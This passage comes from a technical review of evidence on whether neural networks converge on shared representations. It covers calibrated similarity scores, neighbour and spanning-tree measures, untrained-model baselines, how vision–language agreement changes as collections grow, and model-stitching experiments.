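| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
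| CKA with less biased components | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Closeness after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The rotation figures cover only four of the vision models, all from the DINOv2 family. Comparisons between video and language models showed a similar pattern. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while the neighbour score rose with the language model's ability if the video model was large enough.

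Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic claim, which implies it.

The results for the neighbour score are convincing within their scope, but the negative results for CKA need more careful interpretation. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on the global scores, so vision and language models share some of their overall geometry. Most of what disappeared was the increase in this similarity with model ability. For translating between two existing models, that increase matters less than how much they share now.

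The growth may not have vanished entirely, since a correlation of 0.45 remains for linear CKA. The version of CKA in the second row of the table corrects the three parts of the fraction for the limited number of inputs, which already removes most of the effect of width. Its fall from 0.65 to −0.01 therefore presumably comes mainly from the correction for picking the best layers, which Shi and colleagues dispute. The table of trends also omits RSA. Because RSA uses all pairs of inputs and has a chance level near zero, it would have been a useful check on whether global agreement fails to grow.

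A linear map can translate perfectly between two representations whose distances differ, if one is a stretched version of the other. Gröger and colleagues tested one score that is unaffected by most such stretching, a variant of CCA that first discards the directions with little variation. Its trend disappeared with the DINOv2 models too. This is some evidence that stretching is not the whole explanation for the missing agreement in distances, although a trend across models can't show how well a linear map would work for any one pair.

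Gröger and colleagues also tried to test distances between close neighbours. They used a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of two activations at distance r with exp(−r²/2σ²), which approaches zero as r grows. With σ set to 0.1, so that only very close activations count, the raw scores were near 1 but most of the calibrated scores were close to zero. They take this as a sign that inputs have the same neighbours in different models, but at different distances.

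The test may be too insensitive to show that. At a distance of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.000004. If few activations are closer together than this, nearly every entry in both tables is close to zero, except each input's similarity to itself. Such tables match regardless of what the networks have learned, which would explain why the raw scores were near 1 and why shuffling didn't change them.

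### Separating distances from scale

The comparison between CKA and the neighbour score has a second weakness because the scores differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on the exact similarities, while the neighbour score is local and ignores them. Either difference could explain why only one score lost its trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences with a global score that ignores distances.

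Their score uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. To build it, one goes through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and links each pair that isn't already connected, directly or through other inputs. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of these links that two networks' trees share.

Suppose one network puts dog and wolf at a distance of 1, cat and lion at 2, and dog and cat at 3, with all other pairs farther apart. Those three links form its tree. A second network puts dog and cat at 1, dog and wolf at 4, and cat and lion at 5. Its only other pair closer than 5 is wolf and cat, at 4.5, but the tree doesn't link them because both are already connected through dog. The two trees are therefore identical and the score is 1, even though the distances differ and dog's nearest neighbour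 is wolf in the first network and cat in the second.

You et al. used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration. Every pair shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with the size of both the language and vision models. They conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and that relations converge globally as well as locally.

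The evidence that the agreement is global is weaker than it looks. If no two distances are exactly equal, the tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links are of this kind, so at least half of the tree is local information. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may join nearby inputs, and they use "global" only to mean that the links together connect everything. The tree score and the neighbour score also have a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Local and global relations may converge together, or the two scores may largely measure the same thing. A sharper test would count only the links that bridge separate clusters.

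Their evidence on distances is better. They kept the neighbours and links that two networks share, and gave each a weight according to how closely the networks agree on its length:

w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

Here a and b are the two distances, each divided by a typical large distance in its own network. τ sets how much disagreement the score tolerates and is unrelated to the threshold in the calibration. For each value of τ, the table shows the weight of a shared link whose lengths differ by 10% and the average share of the calibrated scores that remained.

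| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Part of this fall is automatic, because a stricter setting lowers the weight of every imperfect match. You et al. therefore checked whether larger models still agreed more than smaller ones of the same family. The average rank correlation between the neighbour score and language model size fell from 0.74 at τ = 1 to 0.29 at τ = 0.0001, and the one between the tree score and vision model size fell from 0.85 to −0.17. A uniform fall in the scores would not have affected these correlations, so as models grow, they seem to come to agree more on relations than on exact distances. The same pattern appeared when they replaced distance with cosine similarity, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

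The 85.6% at the loosest setting is about what one would see if every shared distance differed by 17% between the two networks. Someone searching for similar images might not notice a difference of that size, but it could scramble the order of an input's nearest neighbours, because in representations with many dimensions the nearest is often only slightly closer than the twentieth. The figure also covers only relations that the two networks share, so it probably understates the overall disagreement.

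Both studies compared language models with models of images or video. The view that networks share only relations is much less convincing for networks trained on the same kind of data. McCann found that a single rotation accounted for most of the difference between training runs of one small language model, and Cheng and colleagues used rotations to transfer facts from one language model to another. Neither result would be likely if distances differed greatly between the networks. Most plausibly, distances match fairly well between networks trained on the same kind of data and poorly between networks trained on different kinds. Koepke and colleagues challenge even the match in neighbours across different kinds of data, arguing that the shared neighbourhoods are coarse.

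### Similarity in untrained networks

Shuffling corrects for similarity that arises by chance, but networks can also resemble each other for other uninteresting reasons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems, divided equally among mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main group was 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

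As a baseline, they ran the same comparison on models with their random starting weights. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Width can't explain the difference, because the trained and untrained versions of a model are equally wide. The neighbour score was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Its chance level is about 0.006, given five neighbours among 800 problems.

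An untrained model has learned nothing, so this agreement must come from the prompts and the models' shared design. Two prompts with many words in common will probably produce similar activations in almost any transformer, trained or not. Usama and Chang conclude that training pushes models apart from a similar starting point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge as they learn.

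Correcting the score by shuffling prompts wouldn't remove this kind of similarity, because it appears only when each prompt is matched with itself, and shuffling breaks that match. Gröger and colleagues found in a simulation that calibrated CKA stays at zero for random networks that receive the same inputs. But their inputs were random numbers, with hardly any structure for the networks to preserve, whereas real prompts resemble one another in many ways. A study of similarity between language models should therefore report scores for untrained models alongside those for trained ones.

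The finding casts less doubt on the comparisons between vision and language models. Vision models receive pixels and language models receive words, so untrained models have no common input whose structure both could pass on. Agreement between them after training is therefore much harder to explain without learning.

### Similar representations and different answers

Usama and Chang also sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on the harder problems (0.645) than on the easier ones (0.584). Pairs of models were more alike when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). If representations were similar because the models had a correct picture of the world, one would expect the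 opposite.

These are raw CKA values, and groups of a few hundred problems are small for models with thousands of neurons per layer. CKA was 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, which means almost nothing with so few inputs. The comparison between hard and easy problems is fairer because the two groups are similar in size. Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, fit the same pattern.

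The pattern does not hold for every subject. It was clear for science and common misconceptions, but the difference for common sense was only 0.007. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while other subjects allow many. They also found that attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different words, was more spread out on hard problems, which might blur the differences between models. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known, and the evidence on attention is only correlational.

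To find out where models diverge, Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models read a problem in similar ways and then reason about it differently. This would be important for translation, because a monitor might look for a model's decisions in the later layers. However, they also report an average of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Late layers also prepare the next word, which models with different vocabularies may have to do differently even if they reason in the same way.

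In their last experiment, Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so little information about correctness carried over. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed in a test limited to the five problems that all models had solved, and 5.5% changed in a larger test with 224 problems. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that models hold shared information about correctness without using it. But removing directions that barely predict correctness would probably change few answers anyway.

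## The view that vision and language models share only broad categories

The neighbour score between vision and language models survived calibration, so it is probably the best remaining evidence from similarity scores that networks trained on different kinds of data converge. Koepke and colleagues argue that even this agreement is coarse. In their view, a network trained on images and one trained on text may both separate cars from dogs, but they arrange the cars differently.

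Koepke and colleagues borrow a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, shaped by its senses. A tick's world consists of differences in temperature, for example, and a bat's consists of echoes. On their view, a network's training data shapes its representation in a similar way, and the resulting worlds overlap only partly. The vision and language representations may still be equally rich. They present the idea as one they expect future evidence to favour.

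### Why a small collection makes models look alike

Suppose a collection contains a side view of a Volkswagen Beetle, one other car, and a thousand pictures of other things. The other car will be the Beetle's nearest neighbour both in a vision model and in a language model given the captions, so the two models agree. If thousands of cars are added, the vision model's nearest neighbour becomes a different make photographed from the same angle, while the language model's becomes a caption about another Beetle, photographed from the front. The models now disagree, even though each has a closer match than before.

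In a small collection, then, two models may agree on an item's nearest neighbour because the collection contains no better match. The 1,024 Wikipedia images behind the original result are sparse in this sense. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to a million, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2. For captions, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA.

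The score also becomes stricter as the collection grows if k stays the same. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a collection of 1,024 but the closest 0.00007% of a collection of 15 million, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions to get the same score.

### Agreement among millions of images

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and enlarged the collection each model searched. At 15 million items, the score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA had fallen from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The score still fell when they chose the best layers again at each size, used other models, or replaced the captions with detailed ones of about 480 words.

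A stricter score might fall for any two models, so the paper also compares models of the same kind on collections of up to a million items. With k = 1, the score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. These are easy cases, because models from one family share a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP have different recipes, but their score was also much more stable than the one between vision and language models.

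When k grew with the collection so that it always covered the closest 1% of items, the score between vision and language hardly changed. Stronger language models also matched DINOv2 better, whereas at k = 10 that trend largely vanished in the collection of a million items. The models therefore share a coarse arrangement that doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Koepke and colleagues would expect this of any models trained on overlapping internet data.

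They tested how coarse the arrangement is on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with captions averaging 981 words. With 49 images per class, DINOv2's nearest neighbour was in the right class 46.1% of the time and OpenLLaMA's 58.0%, but the two models had the same nearest neighbour only about 11% of the time. With one image per class, they had the same nearest neighbour 23.1% of the time, but both found the right class only 11.7% of the time. The difference came from plausible mistakes that both models made, such as matching a bookstore to a library.

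Although the 11% is evidence of disagreement, it is too high for models that share only the class. If they agreed on the class every time and then chose at random among its 49 images, they would pick the same image about 2% of the time. Some of the excess may come from subgroups within a class, such as dogs on grass and dogs indoors. "Broad categories" therefore slightly understates what the models share, at least when the captions are this detailed.

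### More than one caption per image

The original experiments gave each image only one caption, although an image can have many valid descriptions and a description can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added the images to the collection one at a time, the neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding up to 11 captions per image had a similar effect, as did using real Wikipedia images and captions that occur in several combinations.

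This result is weak evidence about the models. If a prompt has 12 images, the ten nearest neighbours of one may all be other images for the same prompt. The language model has only one copy of that prompt, so its neighbours must be other prompts. The overlap is then close to zero whatever the models have learned. Koepke and colleagues also computed CKA and RSA on the same activations, and both stayed nearly flat. They conclude that the fall comes from the neighbour score and that the geometry the two models share appears unchanged.

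Combining several captions of an image can even increase agreement. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, averaged a language model's activations over several captions of each image and predicted the average from a vision model's activations with a linear map. The predictions improved with each added caption up to about ten. Averaging over several images per caption also helped, but neither kind of averaging helped when the images and captions were mismatched.

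He and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared core of meaning. They may be right, but that core could be coarse, because averaging ten captions removes details that only one of them mentions. Their other finding is harder to explain by coarse similarity. When people preferred one of two images generated from the same prompt, the preferred image matched the language model's activations better. But people may simply have preferred images that contained everything the prompt asked for.

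### Whether the trend with ability continues

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend that Huh and colleagues found continues. They fitted a line to the 19 language models from the original study and used it to predict the scores of 36 newer ones. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the newer models' average, and negative for worse ones. The RSA and CKA scores are calibrated.

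| Benchmark | Neighbour score | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| ARC (science) | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

The trend partly continues for the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in training, but only on the neighbour score. A negative R² only means that the old line doesn't fit, so it doesn't rule out a slower rise. However, curves fitted without assuming a straight line also flattened for RSA and CKA.

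All the vision models in this test were versions of DINOv2. If language models keep improving while the vision model stays the same, their agreement with it may level off because of the vision model's limitations. A fair test of convergence would use increasingly capable models of both kinds.

The captions may matter too. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with the newer DINOv3. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, the neighbour score correlated at 0.46 with MMLU results. On careful captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. Results for ARC were similar, but GSM8K showed no significant relationship, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with what things look like.

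So the trend has not disappeared for every newer model. But the 21 models include older and weaker ones, such as BLOOMZ, so the trend could still level off among the strongest models even though the correlation across all 21 is positive. Herbst and colleagues also used collections of only 1,024 items, so their result concerns coarse agreement.

### Which part of the geometry is shared

The calibrated results of Gröger and colleagues also depend on the Wikipedia captions. Koepke and colleagues object that such terse captions limit the measurable agreement even before calibration. When they had a model write longer captions for the same images, calibrated RSA between vision and language rose from 0.48 to 0.64, and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. They also point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse measure, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is not very local. The same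 applies to You and colleagues, who used the same pairs of models.

Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between models of the same kind. On ImageNet, the agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA.

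The two scores differ so much because the directions that vary most dominate CKA, as they did in the pet example. Koepke and colleagues showed this by reducing each model to its strongest directions and then adding the others back. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with only the top three directions in each model and 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions carry less than a third of each model's variation but 80% of the weight in CKA, which changed by only 0.01 when the others were added back.

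Reproducing each model's own ranking of distances requires the remaining directions, so they are not just noise. Adding them lowered the score between two vision models, or between two language models, by at most 0.02. They therefore hold structure that models of one kind share with each other but not with models of the other kind. This is the strongest evidence for the view. A translation map between vision and language could thus do well on CKA and preserve an object's category while losing much of what distinguishes one member of the category from another.

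The overlap extends beyond three directions, though. Herbst and colleagues found that the neighbour score on the Wikipedia images needed about 100 dimensions, and collapsed when they compressed the activations much further. That is a small fraction of a language model's thousands of dimensions, but it could encode more than a few broad distinctions.

### What defenders of convergence can answer

The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, but relative to chance it rose, from about 14 times what random neighbours would give to about 12,000 times. Most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues found at the larger scale were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, but even if nine in ten were, the rest would exceed chance by a factor of more than a thousand. However, models that agreed only on categories would also easily exceed chance.

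A low neighbour score also doesn't rule out a useful connection between two models. The image and text halves of CLIP, which learned from captions, score only 0.29 on the careful captions used by Herbst and colleagues. Some pairs of separately trained vision and language models exceed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of the same kind of model. Since CLIP can match images to captions despite its low score, the separately trained pairs may also share enough structure for such matching.

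Saha, He and Khosla (2026) tested this directly in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*. They fitted rotations between vision and language models on 800 images and captions, then searched among 200 new ones. Given a caption, the aligned models ranked the right image first 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for CLIP. Given an image, they ranked the right caption first 41.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for CLIP. This is impressive for rotations, but with only 200 candidates, many captions have just one image of roughly the right kind, so matching broad categories could be enough to find it.

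Rotations can also connect the directions that affect what models produce. For each word, a method called the *Jacobian lens* finds the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation, fitted on some words, also approximately maps the directions for other words from a language model to a vision model. In a model that handles both images and text, adding a rotated direction to the activations for part of an image changed the object the model reported there. Since each direction stands for a word or a class, the result is good evidence that categories translate, which Koepke and colleagues don't deny.

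The best answer is the one Huh and colleagues gave, that captions leave out information the images contain. Two vision models see the same pixels and two language models read the same words, so a vision model and a language model, which receive different inputs, should not be expected to agree as closely. If a caption omits the angle of the car, for example, no language model could group cars by angle. The scores plateau early as captions get longer, which is evidence against this explanation, but it is not decisive. The scores use an average of a language model's activations over all the words, and an average over 500 words may lose details that the model represented.

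### Images that bring models together

All these scores are averages over a collection, and agreement varies a great deal between images. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, measured it one image at a time. They took four large vision models and rotated their representations of the 1,024 Wikipedia images to fit a common average as closely as possible. The disagreement of model j about image i is then

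r(i, j) = ‖xᵢⱼQⱼ − mᵢ‖

where xᵢⱼ is the model's activation for the image, Qⱼ is the model's rotation, and mᵢ is the image's position in the common average. An image's dispersion is the mean of these distances over the four models.

Vision and language models also agreed more on images with low dispersion. On a score that compares similarities only among close neighbours, their agreement was up to twice as high for these images as for random or high-dispersion ones. Removing the quarter of images with the highest dispersion raised the score for every pair of models, and removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it. Dispersion seems to be partly a property of the image, since the dispersion measured across three vision models predicted how far the fourth would deviate (correlations of 0.21 to 0.43).

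Two of the four vision models learned from captions, so their average may favour images that are easy to describe. Hosseini and colleagues leave open what the low-dispersion images have in common. Saha and colleagues offer a partial answer: using a similar method on ImageNet, they found that vision models agreed most on clear, typical examples of a class and least on cluttered or ambiguous pictures. Language models likewise agreed more on predictable sentences.

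This fits the coarse view fairly well, because an image's category describes it best when the image is typical. It also means that a translation map fitted and tested on typical inputs will probably do worse on unusual ones, and the average score won't reveal it.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Koepke and colleagues propose converting an image to text and back to see how much information survives. They suspect that much will be lost if the text is shorter than a thousand words. This test would measure how much a description can hold, but defenders of convergence already accept that descriptions are incomplete. The dispute is about whether vision and language models arrange the same information differently.

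One could test that by generating scenes from a known list of facts, such as the make, colour and angle of a car, and stating every fact in the description. One would then compare a vision model and a language model within a category, for example with the version of RSA that Koepke and colleagues restrict to images of one class. The right benchmark would be the agreement between two language models that read differently worded descriptions of the same scenes, since they too would receive different inputs. If the vision model and the language model agreed as well as the two language models did, missing information would explain the present gap. If the language model still grouped cars by make and the vision model by angle, the coarse view would be right about current models.

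Testing whether that difference is permanent requires changing the training. Balestriero and LeCun found that agreement between vision and language follows a scaling law in two quantities, the number of training samples and the share of training pairs that show the same scene. The law predicted the results of 85 new runs in advance, about as accurately as repeating each run with a different random start would have. One could train models on more such pairs and repeat the test with the generated cars. If agreement within the category rose along with the overall score, the gap would come from current training methods, and the idea that images and text lead to separate representations would lose most of its support.

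## The view that a working connection does not show the same content

Similarity scores do not show whether one network can use another's activations. Stitching tests this directly by joining parts of two networks through a small trained connector. The joined network often performs about as well as the originals, and several researchers have taken this as evidence that the originals learned much the same thing. Sceptics accept the result but argue that it does not support this conclusion, because a connection can work perfectly between two networks that have nothing in common except that both sort their inputs into groups.

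### How stitching works

The network that supplies the early layers is called the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take two trained networks and cut each one after a chosen layer.
2. Keep the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it. Freeze both parts so that their weights can't change.
3. Put a connector between them, usually an affine map.
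4. Run training inputs through the joined network and adjust only the connector, so as to reduce the error on the task (the "task loss").
5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with the receiver's own.

If A is the sender and B the receiver, the result is a penalty:

penalty = minₛ L(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − L(B)

Here L is the error, s is the connector, and ∘ means that the part on the right feeds into the part on the left. If the receiver alone gets 7% of images wrong and the joined network gets 8% wrong, the penalty is one percentage point. The penalty can also be negative.

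Most of the experiments use convolutional networks, whose activations form a grid with one list of numbers for each region of the image. The connector applies the same map to every list, so it can't move information between regions. If each list has 64 numbers, the connector has 4,160 adjustable quantities, compared with about 11 million in ResNet-18, a common image network.

### Networks that can be joined

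The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their receiver was AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They used three senders of similar design, one trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on a mixture of both. They trained the connectors on ImageNet. AlexNet alone had an error of 43%. The table shows the error of the joined networks.

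| Layers taken from the sender | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a connector, the error was over 99%, so the networks' coordinates were incompatible. With a connector, the first two layers were almost interchangeable, regardless of which photographs the sending network was trained on. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images in a generic way and that later layers are more specific to the task.

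Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a general test of whether networks converge. They described two extremes: trained networks might all differ internally, like snowflakes, or all be alike, like the happy families in *Anna Karenina*. If they are alike, it should be possible to plug one good network's layers into another with little loss of performance.

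Their results mostly favoured the second picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they joined networks of the same design with different random starting values. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, and the result was similar when the two networks were trained on entirely separate photographs. Layers from networks that learned their features without labels could replace those of networks trained with labels, with a penalty of up to 5 points. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

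Poor labels also did surprisingly little damage. Bansal and colleagues trained some senders only to tell animals from objects, and others on labels that were partly or wholly random. The first half of these networks' layers worked about as well in a normal ten-class network as that network's own first half, except when all the labels were random. Better senders even improved weaker receivers, as when early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000.

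It was reasonable to infer from this that the networks had learned similar things. The connector is simple, and it evidently couldn't do the task alone, because the penalty was high, especially at later layers, when Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. There was also no guarantee that the better sender would help the weaker receiver, since it could have learned features that the receiver's late layers couldn't use.

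Stitching also ignores differences that don't matter for the task. If someone appends 1,000 random numbers to every activation, CKA falls, but a connector can discard them. Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means stitching can't detect the loss of anything the task doesn't require, like the setting in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, a close relative of CKA, to derive a bound on the error after stitching. Two networks with similar tables of inner products should therefore be easy to join. The dispute is about whether two networks that are easy to join must be similar.

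### Joining layers that do not correspond

Bansal and colleagues joined only layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image networks on CIFAR-10, each with an accuracy above 90%, and joined all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks. They expected each layer of the sender to fit one or two layers of the receiver.

Instead, nearly every layer of the sender could be joined to any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90%. Even an activation from near the end of the sender, fed in near the start of the receiver, still led to the right answer. Joins from an early layer to a much later one did not work. Untrained networks again scored poorly, except in some joins near the very start or end.

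If accuracy measured similarity, the last layers of a network would be similar to almost all the layers before them. Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations for the high accuracy. Late layers might keep far more detail about the image than people usually assume. Or, in what they call the hacking hypothesis, the connector might produce activations that differ from the receiver's usual ones but still lead to the right answer. They tested this hypothesis by comparing the connector's outputs with the receiver's normal activations, but the differences were too inconsistent to confirm or reject it.

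A third possibility, which they also mention, is that the connector has to preserve only the class. Suppose the sender's late activations form ten tight clusters, one for each class. If the centres of the clusters are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points. Training then only has to find ten points that the receiver's remaining layers assign to the right classes, and these need not resemble anything the receiver normally computes. In a convolutional network the connector has less freedom, because it applies the same map to every region, but the high accuracies suggest that it has enough. This would also explain why the joins work in only one direction, since early activations don't form such clusters.

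### Connectors that produce unusual activations

Training the connector on the task is only one way to fit it. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two:

- Task-loss matching minimises the error of B_late(T(A_early(x))) on the task.
- Direct matching minimises the distance between T(A_early(x)) and B_early(x).

Direct matching trains the connector to reproduce the activation that the receiver itself would have computed for the same input, while task-loss matching allows any activation that leads to the right answer.

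An experiment by Csiszárik and colleagues shows how much freedom this gives the connector. They joined a network to itself, starting with a connector that left the activations unchanged. They then trained the connector to keep accuracy high while making its output as unlike the normal activations as possible, as measured by CKA. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed.

That connector was trained to be different, but Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that ordinary task training has a similar effect. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested each similarity measure in two ways. The first test was whether the measure rated each layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. The second, the layer-matching test that had made CKA popular, was whether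 it matched corresponding layers in two networks of the same design. The table shows how often each measure gave the right layer.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Remaining distance, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
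| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task-loss matching, three quarters of the transformer layers matched another layer better than they matched themselves. This is partly because so many joins work almost perfectly that tiny differences in accuracy decide which ranks first. It is still a serious defect in a measure of similarity. None of the measures did well at matching layers between transformers.

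Balogh and Jelasity then tested the hacking hypothesis. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell activations produced by CIFAR-10 photographs from those produced by unrelated images, and ran it on the connectors' outputs. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random connector output as more unusual than a random normal activation, so guessing would score 0.5. For most task-trained connectors the AUROC was close to 1, even when the joined network was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. In some cases, a connector that joined a layer to itself initially left the activations unchanged, but training moved them out of the normal range.

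An unusual activation can still have the right content. Doubling every number in an activation would make it look abnormal without removing any information. So the detectors show that receivers often work with activations they would not normally produce, but they don't show that the content differs.

### Joining networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built networks that they knew relied on different information and checked whether stitching would reveal the difference.

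They began with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gave each digit its own background colour, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify it. The receiver had trained on digits with random background colours, so it could use only shape. One sender had learned to identify the background colour and ignore the digit, and another had trained only on plain coloured squares. On images where shape and colour agreed, the receiver alone was 97.8% accurate, and with the early layers of either sender it reached 99.9%.

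To rule out the possibility that the colour networks still passed on some information about shape, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connector on plain coloured squares. The receivers had been trained on grey digits and were 99.0% accurate on them. After stitching, they sorted the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer tested, although the images contained no digits. The researchers then removed the sender and successfully trained a connector to the digit network from ten random vectors and thousands of noisy copies of each.

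For example, suppose the sender's activation is (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green, while the receiver's is (3, 1) for a zero and (−1, 2) for a one. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2) maps red to a zero and green to a one. Swapping the rows gives an equally good connector that maps red to a one and green to a zero. The labels used to train the connector determine the pairing, since nothing in either network makes one pairing better than the other.

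Smith and colleagues showed the same thing with a single network. They joined a digit classifier to itself and shifted the labels by one, so that the right answer for a picture of a 7 was 8. The connector learned the shift, most reliably at later layers. A 7 and an 8 must have different content in this network, or it couldn't tell them apart. Yet a simple connector turned one into the other, and accuracy stayed high.

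They also tried larger networks. One ImageNet classifier relied mostly on texture and another, trained on images with altered textures, relied on shape. A third network identified ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. Each row of the table is a single run, with accuracies in percent.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver alone |
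|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Texture → shape | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Shape → texture | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

In the second row, the joined network sorted photographs of ten kinds of object into ten species of bird, with each kind arbitrarily matched to one species. It was more accurate than the birdsong network was at identifying actual birds. The last row shows that stitching can fail. Smith and colleagues suspect that the shape network did not separate the classes well enough, but the join could also have failed because training didn't find a good connector.

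They think the joins work because the sender's activations are well clustered, which fits with the drop in accuracy when they added more noise to the random clusters. Clustering also explains why the earlier control with untrained networks was not enough. An untrained network doesn't sort images by class, so its failure shows the connector can't do the sorting. But the connector can still attach new labels to groups the sender has already sorted, whatever the sender used to sort them.

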